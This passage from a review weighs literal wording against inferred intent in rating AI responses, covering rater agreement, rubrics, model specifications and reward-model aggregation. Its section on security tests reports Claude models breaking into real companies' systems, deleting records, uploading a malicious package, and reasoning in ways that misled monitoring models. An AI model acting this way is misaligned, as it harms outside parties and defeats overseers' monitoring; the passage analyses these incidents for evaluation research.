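Hart's side argues that nobody could plan around a law if officials could set aside its text whenever they thought it didn't serve the law's purpose. This is a good argument, and Fuller's examples don't refute it, but it is weaker for a request than for a law. A law binds strangers who have only the text to go on, whereas the request comes from one person, the secretary, and the AI can usually ask her what she meant. The raters, though, have to read her request much like a statute, because they are strangers to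 her and have to reach verdicts that other strangers will share.

### Judges who have to match each other

For *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues asked people in 15 countries whether various acts broke a rule. People relied more on the rule's letter than on its spirit, but the margin varied widely between countries, depending on how much people let their moral view of the act affect their verdict. Legal experts did this less than laypeople and stayed closer to the text.

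The researchers then had people play a coordination game in pairs. Players had an incentive to give the same verdict as a partner they couldn't communicate with, and this moved their verdicts further toward the literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues explain this by treating the text as a focal point, something people can coordinate on without communicating. Two people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still each predict how the other will read its words.

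Raters of AI responses are often in a similar position. They work alone, and if their employer checks how often they match each other, each has a reason to predict what the others will say instead of working out what the tenant wanted. If they respond as the players did, agreement will rise without anyone learning more about the tenant. The experiments were about rules, not requests, so this is a guess about raters, but it is a reason to be wary when a project reports that agreement improved after it started scoring raters on agreement.

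Some evidence suggests that language models also lean toward formal rules. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the lower court had followed precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, whereas sympathy did influence the judges. This is only indirect evidence about whether models favor a rule's letter over its purpose, since sympathy for a defendant isn't the purpose of a rule. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

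### Which intent?

To judge a response by what the person wanted, a rater has to decide which of the person's wants counts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI could follow. The table applies them to the tenant's letter.

| What the AI follows | Gabriel's definition, in short | What it might do with the tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
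| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Leave out the word "heating" but complain about a freezing bedroom |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | Leave out the whole subject |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | Mention the heating, because she raised it in every earlier letter |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Mention it, if the law entitles her to a reduction and she doesn't know |
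| Interest or well-being | What is best for me, objectively | Advise her to move somewhere warmer |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Weigh fairness to the landlord too |

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, reports that technical researchers broadly agree that AI should not interpret instructions with extreme literalism. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, researchers trained an AI to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel therefore thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instruction and intention, but warns that this may require a complete model of human language and of the institutions and customs that give words their implied meaning.

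Gabriel argues that following a person's intentions also has limits. Some intentions refer directly to values, as when a person asks an AI to do what is best for everyone. An AI that works much faster than people can't wait for them to form an intention about each step. People's intentions can be misinformed, irrational or cruel.

The alternatives lower in the table have problems too. A person's behavior doesn't settle what they want, because many different sets of preferences could explain it. Behavior also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. Working out what the tenant would want if she were better informed means correcting her observed preferences by some outside standard. Gabriel favors principles that combine a person's direction with limits on what the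 AI may do for them.

Each standard further down the table relies on facts that are harder for a judge to get. A rater can tell whether the letter contains the word "heating" by reading it, and could ask the tenant whether she meant the whole subject. To judge by her revealed preferences, a rater would need her past letters, and to judge by her interest, a view about what makes a life go well. Raters seem likely to agree less at each step, though nobody has compared the six standards on the same responses.

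Under a common definition in alignment research, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants, even if it misunderstands and gets it wrong. The AI that put the heating back may have been trying sincerely, but its letter still failed. A rater who sees only the letter can't tell an honest misreading from indifference.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions "while respecting their explicit wording and underlying intent." It ranked instructions by source, with its own rules first, then those of developers who build products on the models, then users' requests, and finally guidelines that anyone could override. Models were to set aside a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with the wording or implied intent of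 a higher-ranked one. They could also disregard an instruction they suspected was a mistake, which would cover a request to delete the column headings.

According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lets users change defaults for tone and style implicitly. In the Spec's example, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI's reasons are that these defaults shouldn't drift based on a model's impressions and that an explicit request keeps the change visible.

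So the AI may infer what the person meant when a wrong guess would do little harm, but should follow the words of the request when a wrong guess would do serious harm and be hard to notice. This is a sensible rule, and raters could use it too. A letter in a slightly wrong tone is a minor problem, but one that breaks the tenant's promise is a serious one.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they have to understand what people intend and value, not just interpret specific instructions, so that they can act well in situations the instructions don't cover.

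Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. According to one new passage, a model that follows instructions only literally lets people down in cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants its models to raise the relevant consideration and leave the decision with the person. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

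Under the new text, models should cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request where they can, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. A model following this advice would leave the heating out of the tenant's letter and tell her separately that it might be her strongest argument.

Mowshowitz approves of most of the changes but complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a reader or a model what to do in a hard case. OpenAI said in March that it aimed to put its examples close to an important decision boundary. If Mowshowitz is right, people who judge responses by the Spec will get the least help with requests where the two standards conflict.

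The new Spec also covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's idea of what someone wants. According to Mowshowitz, models should adjust to this history without overriding the details of a request. This helps the model understand what people mean, but may make its responses harder to judge. Suppose the tenant never wrote "leave out the heating", but had told the AI last month about her promise. A letter that skips the heating is then right, but a rater who sees only today's request will think the AI missed her best argument.

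In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one can be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's choice. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules, but both lead to the same result for the tenant's letter.

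Developers can also train a model to favor either the words of a request or the intent behind it. OpenAI warned in its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more freely. A prompt that had relied on the older models to infer intent might need an extra sentence to get the same result.

### Security tests that reached real systems

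In 2026, AI companies found accidents in which the wording of an instruction differed from its intent, with serious consequences. Anthropic described three of them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model taking a security test got into real organizations' systems without permission.

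The tests gave a model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. All four prompts stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic reports that no prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the secret.

A judge who goes only by the words finds little to object to, because nothing in the prompts told the models to stay away from other systems. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The company had the same name as the fictional target, so the attack fit the wording of the prompt.

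A judge who goes by intent fails all four, because nobody who sets up a security exercise wants a stranger's company broken into. Even raters who often disagree would probably agree on this, so intent isn't always the harder standard to apply.

The models also misjudged the intent. The statement that there was no internet implied that anything a model could reach was part of the exercise, which was a fair inference as long as the statement seemed true. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real, which should have led it to drop that inference. Instead, it assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name, and it almost never questioned the assumption.

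Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident with stronger evidence that the environment was real, and it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

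In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. Anthropic also notes that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they were given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task.

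The most serious objection to letting an AI act on inferred intent is that the AI also has a task to finish, so it may favor the reading of the request that lets it continue. This bias can spread to the judge. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

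Clearer wording would probably have helped with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer wording might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which was the most likely of the models to act against parties outside the scope in later simulated tests. In a replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

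In such situations, OpenAI's October Model Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test or is described as one. With this rule, the model doesn't have to guess what is real. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects must count too. The wording would matter in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model mistook the real company for its target, so the break-in was the main effect of its actions. The rule might not cover the break-in if read literally, but it obviously does given its purpose, so a model still has to understand what the rule is for to apply it correctly.

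### Weighing the two standards

Every judge can see the words of a request, so judges can agree about them without knowing anything about the requester. But the words are sometimes a poor guide to what she wants. A calculation with invented numbers shows how judges can agree about the words and still be wrong about what she wants.

Suppose that judging a response by the words of the request gives the same verdict as the requester's own on 80% of responses. One set of judges goes by the words and applies them correctly 97% of the time. Another set guesses what the requester meant and matches the requester's verdict 88% of the time. All the mistakes are independent.

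| | Judges who go by the words | Judges who infer intent |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree with each other | 94% | 79% |
| One judge matches the requester | 78% | 88% |
| A majority of three matches the requester | 80% | 96% |

Choosing judges by how much they agree with each other would favor the wrong ones, those who go by the words of the request. Adding more of these judges hardly helps, because going by the words gives the wrong verdict on a fifth of the responses.

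The comparison depends on how well the judges know the requester. If they guessed her verdict correctly less than 78% of the time, a single judge would do better going by the words alone. The judges' guesses are also probably not independent, because people who know equally little about the tenant will tend to make the same guess about the heating, and a vote doesn't correct mistakes they share.

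A rule that inference may make an AI more cautious but never less handles several of the cases well, though it can still let the AI override the user. It allows an AI to spare the column headings, which is more cautious than its instructions, and it stops an AI from using inference to give itself permission, as the security-test models did. But it also allows an AI to silently hold back an angry email because the user might regret it, which overrides her choice. The tenant's instruction to leave out the heating was itself cautious, yet an AI that restored the heating could say it was protecting her.

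Judges would do better to treat an explicit choice as binding unless the words are clearly a slip, and to use inferred intent for what the request leaves open. An AI that thinks the requester has chosen badly can say so, and judges should give it credit for that. Under this rule, judges would reach the right verdict on the headings and on the tenant's letter. They would also mark the models in the security tests as failing, because the testers had left the scope open and breaking into real companies was never a plausible reading of what they wanted.

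Under this rule, raters must still decide what counts as a slip. If the tenant had asked for a letter under 20 words, "20" might be a typing error for 200 or a limit on a text message, and two careful raters could disagree. In such cases, they could give separate verdicts on whether the response followed the literal wording and whether the tenant would probably be satisfied. That is more work, and the second verdict is still a guess. But when the two verdicts differ, the developer learns that the request needs another look, which a single pass or fail would have hidden.

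## Do written rules and rubrics make judges agree?

Asking raters to judge separately whether a response follows the wording of a request and whether it would probably satisfy the requester is already a very short rubric. Developers extend this method when they replace the question "Did it follow the request?" with a list of yes-or-no criteria. Such lists often make raters agree more, but some of the gain can come from whoever wrote the list settling disputes in advance, as a shared rubric would have done for the business school case graders.

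### Turning a request into criteria

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split the instruction "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" into three yes-or-no questions: whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it is helpful for writing reviews. A model's score is its share of yes answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

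Here $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response to instruction $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is the number of criteria for that instruction.

The tenant's request for a persuasive letter to her landlord in under 200 words could become five criteria:

| Criterion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Is it a letter? | Her words |
| Is it addressed to the landlord? | Her words |
| Does it have fewer than 200 words? | Her words |
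| Does it ask the landlord to do something specific? | The rubric's author, as part of what "persuasive" means |
| Does it describe a problem with the flat? | The rubric's author, guessing why she is writing |

Raters will rarely disagree about the criteria taken from her words. Whether the letter asks for something specific is a sensible stand-in for part of "persuasive", and much easier to judge. Whether it describes a problem is just as easy to judge but may be the wrong test. If she wants a lower rent because similar flats nearby have become cheaper, a good letter needn't mention any problem, and every rater will agree that it fails that criterion.

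The author could have kept the tenant's own word and asked, "Is the letter persuasive?" That question assumes nothing about her, but raters would still have to decide for themselves what "persuasive" means. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the hotel questionnaire, because people don't agree on what "helpful" means.

### What the questions did for agreement

Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 of InFoBench's instructions, first by grading each response from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of judgments into verdicts on which of two models had done better, with ties allowed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.284 for the grades and 0.532 for the questions, a large gain that fits the high agreement on single constraints in MOSAIC. Because the experts always graded first, they knew the responses better when they answered the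 questions, which may have raised their agreement a little.

The questions also changed what the experts were measuring. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the same experts' two rankings of the same responses and found a Kendall correlation of only a little over 0.5. One likely reason is that the score counts every question equally. A letter that failed only "Is it persuasive?" would still meet four of the five criteria, though the tenant might think it useless.

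Splitting the judgment into yes-or-no questions didn't help automated judges. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.536 when both gave overall grades and 0.464 when both answered the questions, with GPT-4o taking each one in a separate call. It fell to 0.167 when GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call, because it said yes too readily. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. Grades and yes-or-no answers are different scales, so small differences between these correlations mean little, but the drop from answering all the questions at once is too large to dismiss.

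### One set of rules, three judges

OpenAI's Model Spec is a much longer set of written rules than any of these rubrics, and strong models still disagree about what it requires. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built deliberately difficult test cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write a user request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values. They then added versions in which the user clearly favored one value. After they removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.

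Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec and decided whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 67.5% to 76.8% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

In one case, a parent planned to homeschool because evolution and climate change conflicted with the family's beliefs. The parent asked for a science curriculum that avoided both topics and still prepared the children for college. The model wrote a detailed outline that omitted both. o3 judged this compliant because the outline contained no scientific falsehoods and gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude judged it non-compliant because deliberately omitting two well-established theories broke the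 Spec's rule on factual accuracy.

Both judges read the response correctly and disagreed only about whether a true but incomplete account can be inaccurate. OpenAI could settle that with one more sentence in the Spec, but it would first have to decide on an answer.

Claude wasn't always the stricter judge, so the low agreement isn't just due to one judge having a higher bar. When a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm worked, Claude accepted a simplified educational example, but o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

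The requests were designed to set values against each other, so 0.42 is a poor guide to agreement on everyday requests. Stronger judges have also been released since. The three models never judged the responses without the Spec, and they might have agreed even less without it.

### How a rule changes with its surroundings

Judges can disagree just as much about a single rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 56 rules and gave them to five open models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

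They then borrowed a remedy from law and told all five models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, the models generally agreed with each other more when given this guidance. But in some conversations, narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts. A developer could therefore raise agreement with either instruction, but the verdicts would sometimes depend on which one they chose.

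A judge's verdict on one rule can also depend on whether it sees other rules at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and had six judges apply them to 500 conversations, both one rule at a time and all together. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57.

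The verdict on the full list contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Liao and colleagues describe the judges as more lenient when they see the full list, but the separate checks may also be too strict, because each rule adds another chance of a false violation. If that chance were 1% per rule, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false violation in about 44% of conversations. Without human verdicts on the same conversations, we can't tell which method was more accurate.

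Clear wording doesn't guarantee agreement either. One rubric in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required a response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. Judges gave it very different scores because some penalize a clear violation much more heavily than others.

### When a better rubric lowers agreement

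Adding detail to a rubric can reduce agreement by making judges decide something they could previously ignore. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot study of this effect. An AI received reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each part. Mohammadi then labeled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and repeated this with new responses after each change to the rubric.

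| Round | Rubric | Parts on which they agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | New verdict for a correct answer with an unsupported claim added | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Rules added on what counts as a claim | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, with a stronger judge | Same | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first round were about correct answers that included an extra claim, a case the rubric didn't cover. The new verdict covered that case, but agreement fell sharply. Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, five were Mohammadi's errors (four of them about refusals), three were clear errors by the judge, and four were borderline.

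The hard cases were mostly answers that made the material sound firmer than it was. For example, the material said most programs require an English score of 6.5, and an answer said the score needed is 6.5. The original rubric gave judges no way to mark this, so its kappa of 0.89 is high partly because judges were never asked about overstatement. The later rubric is better for a student relying on the answer, despite its lower kappa.

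The study is tiny, with ten responses per round. One person supplied the test questions, wrote the rubric and did all the labeling. The responses also differed between rounds, so the rise from 0.45 to 0.52 could easily be chance. The fall from 28 matches to 18 is harder to explain by chance.

### No best version of the instructions

If a rubric simply explained the task, a fuller one should help most judges. A much larger study of university marking found otherwise. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked, and had three models mark them again. On a subset of about 150, they tried 27 prompts, made by crossing three properties with three options each:

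- **Criteria:** none, short grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric
- **Help with the scale:** none, the usual spread of marks, or that spread plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class first

The prompt that came closest to the staff's marks was different for each model:

| Model | Criteria | Help with the scale | Method |
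|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Usual spread | Degree class first |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | Usual spread | Criterion by criterion |
| GPT-5.4 | Short grade boundaries | Usual spread and warning | Criterion by criterion |

On average, the full rubric made almost no difference to Claude and GPT, and it increased Gemini's error by 1.26 marks out of 100. The best prompt also varied between universities, although some of this variation may be noise because the sample from each was small.

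Staff had marked the work against the same published criteria, so their shared understanding of a good essay must include things a model doesn't get from the document. However, each assignment had only one agreed human mark, and other research has found that university markers often disagree, so some of the errors attributed here to a model may be the markers' errors.

The three models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan University, which is also where they were furthest from the staff's marks.

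### Clearing up confusion or moving the choice

A rubric can raise agreement in two ways. It may prevent avoidable disagreements, such as those caused by raters forgetting the word limit or not knowing whether spelling counts. Or the person who writes it may make a disputed choice for all the raters.

The best support for the first explanation comes from judges that agree more with people who were judging for themselves. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model that compared pairs of sets of search results matched human annotators on 68.7% of 2,000 pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. The rubric probably helped by telling the model what to look for. But the annotators were judging other people's searches, so the gain doesn't show that the model agreed more with the searchers themselves.

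Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found evidence for the second explanation. They had five automated judges score news summaries, identified the parts of the rubric on which the judges split, and had another model rewrite only those parts. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their correlation with expert ratings hardly changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left alpha almost unchanged, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed ones.

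The model that rewrote the rubric had data on where the judges disagreed, but not on how the experts interpreted the rubric. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. The rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement on two other data sets, one of them HealthBench's criteria, so the evidence for the result comes from one set of summaries.

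Rubrics written separately for the same task can also produce different scores. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent independently wrote three rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics looked alike, with about ten criteria each, but the score for a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric. A developer who saw only the repeated judgments would think the scores were very stable.

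The author's choice is often deliberate. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, includes criteria for things a user would expect but didn't mention, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. Few people making that move would object. But the same practice would let an author add a criterion about the problem with the tenant's flat.

A rubric can also leave open a choice its author didn't notice. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a request to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the others unchanged. The criteria are that the column exists, the sums are right, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt pastes in the correct numbers instead of formulas, so it passes, but the totals won't update when the sales figures do. Another restyles a heading on a different sheet, and judges have to decide whether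 that counts as a change. Both gaps are easy to miss until someone applies the rubric to real attempts.

### Asking the requester

The two explanations predict different results in experiments that involve the person who made the request:

| Experiment | If the rubric clears up confusion | If the rubric moves the choice to its author |
|---|---|---|
| Ask requesters whether each criterion matches their wish | They accept nearly all of them and add little | They reject some, or name others that are missing |
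| Compare raters' verdicts with the requester's own, with and without the rubric | Raters with the rubric match the requester more often | They match each other more often, but not the requester |
| Give two groups of raters rubrics by different authors | The groups reach the same verdicts | Each group agrees internally, but the groups differ |

Researchers have come close to the first experiment but haven't run it. Annotators for *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) approved 90% of 60 rubrics, but they hadn't made the requests themselves. *RubricBench* (2026) addresses the right question, whether a criterion reflects what the user wanted or is an invention, but has a language model rate this on a five-point scale.

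The nearest attempt is *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write software documentation. It compares machine-written rubrics with criteria collected separately from the projects' maintainers, whose wishes matter in that setting. On 21 tasks, the rubrics covered 89% of what the maintainers wanted, weighted by priority. This figure measures how much the rubrics missed, but not how many of their criteria the maintainers would have rejected.

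InFoBench avoids the problem for its harder instructions because the same expert wrote each instruction and its questions, so the questions match what the author wanted almost by definition. The tenant, however, didn't write her own rubric, and she never included her reasons for writing to her landlord in the request.

Even asking the requester about a rubric's criteria has a drawback, because reading a criterion can change what she wants. A tenant who reads "Does it describe a problem with the flat?" may decide that her letter should, although she hadn't thought of it before. Researchers could reduce this effect by having requesters judge the responses before showing them any rubric.

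## What does rater disagreement do to a training signal?

A model trained on verdicts can learn a misreading that most judges share. When people compare responses, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a language model that scores responses, including ones no person has seen. Checkers and automated judges can supply rewards directly.

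Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give an idealized formula for what reinforcement learning on these scores does to a model:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the chance that the model gave response $y$ before this training, $\pi(y)$ is the chance afterwards, $r(y)$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favors higher-scoring responses.

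### Votes that remove errors and votes that hide a split

Majority votes remove most of the mistakes that raters make independently.

Suppose instead that the tennis club's secretary writes on a Monday, "Book the hall for next Friday." Say 60% of the people who type this mean the Friday of the following week, and 40% mean the Friday four days away. Raters' interpretations split in the same proportions.

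| Raters in the vote | Vote finds the correct verdict, if each rater is right 82% of the time | Vote picks the following week, if 60% read it that way | Vote matches what a requester meant by "next Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| 9 | 99% | 73% | 55% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 60% |

The last column cannot exceed 60%. The labels still look clean, because two separate panels of 101 raters would choose the same date about 96% of the time. A model trained on these labels always books the following week, which is the wrong date for 40% of requesters.

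Keeping every rater's choice instead of the majority's doesn't solve this. A reward model fitted to a 60–40 split scores the following week higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the AI picked each date half the time before training, then by the formula above it picks the following week 60% of the time after training when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% when $\beta$ is 10.

This amplification is also why training on careless labels works. If one date were correct and only 60% of raters spotted it, the score gap would still be 0.41, and choosing that date 98% of the time would be an excellent result. The comparisons alone don't distinguish this case from one in which the instruction is ambiguous.

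Raters may also interpret a phrase differently from requesters. If 60% of raters but only 30% of requesters take the phrase to mean the following week, a large panel would settle on a reading that 70% of requesters did not intend.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing fact "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's preferences but isn't among the reward model's inputs. What the secretary meant is hidden context, and so is the identity of the rater. They proved that a reward model fitted to such comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another response in the pool:

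$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Suppose the AI has a third option, which is to hold the hall on both dates and ask the secretary which one to release. The table gives each response an invented satisfaction score out of 10.

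| Response | Satisfaction of the 60% who mean the following week | Satisfaction of the 40% who mean this week | Borda count | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the following week | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Book this week | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Hold both and ask | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |

Training favors booking the following week, although holding both dates would leave everyone nearly satisfied, because each comparison records which response a person preferred but not by how much.

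Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, which greatly harms the students who need them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for training data that lack information about the annotators. According to Halpern and colleagues, however, two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions, because they show which preferences go together.

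The Borda ranking also depends on which other responses are being compared. Adding a response that nobody wants, one that books this Friday at the wrong hour, changes the winner. People who meant the following week rank it last, and people who meant this Friday rank it third, ahead of the following week. Holding both dates now has the highest Borda count, 0.67 against 0.6 for the following week. The majority could get its first choice back by pretending to prefer the wrong-hour booking to the double one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport in this way.

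Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Booking the following week then wins whether or not the wrong-hour booking is in the pool. But the rule treats a 51–50 vote the same as a unanimous one, so it discards the only sign that people were divided.

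### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. Ideally, the response that books the following week would get a wide range, and the response that holds both dates would get a narrow one. A developer could then rank responses by the low end of their ranges, which penalizes responses that satisfy some people but not others.

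They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking answers by the low end of their score range cut this to 20.3% or 13.4%, depending on how the model represented the range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only about two percentage points, from 68.2%. When they ranked by average score instead, the new models did worse than the standard one, so the gain came from using the low end.

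Zhang and colleagues later found that standard reward models can't detect disagreement between annotators. They tested how well the models separate disputed preference pairs from agreed ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every annotator's label. The 2023 method scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two data sets. A refinement that also uses ties and the strength of each preference scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is better but still not good.

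Zhang and colleagues also found that an automated judge picked a winner about as often for disputed pairs as for pairs with a clear human preference (73.8% and 73.1% in one data set). On underspecified requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. Using those scores as rewards would discourage a model from asking clarifying questions, such as which Friday the secretary meant.

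Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, uses no scores and looks for a model whose responses would not lose on average to those of any other model. When majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several responses. There is no cycle here, since booking the following week beats every alternative, so this method would also choose it every time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes reward models that learn a few weights for each annotator from a small number of comparisons. Such a model might learn how this secretary uses "next Friday", but it would first need some of her own comparisons.

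### Rewards from code and an automated judge

Training without human comparisons avoids voting, but the reward still depends on how well the judge checks each constraint. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check hard constraints, which concern length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check soft constraints such as style. The code and the model each give a single score of 0 or 1 for all the constraints they check, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

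They first tested the judges on pairs of responses to the same instruction, where the task was to pick the one that followed it better. (The test set is called IFBench but is not the IFBench that Pyatkin and colleagues built.)

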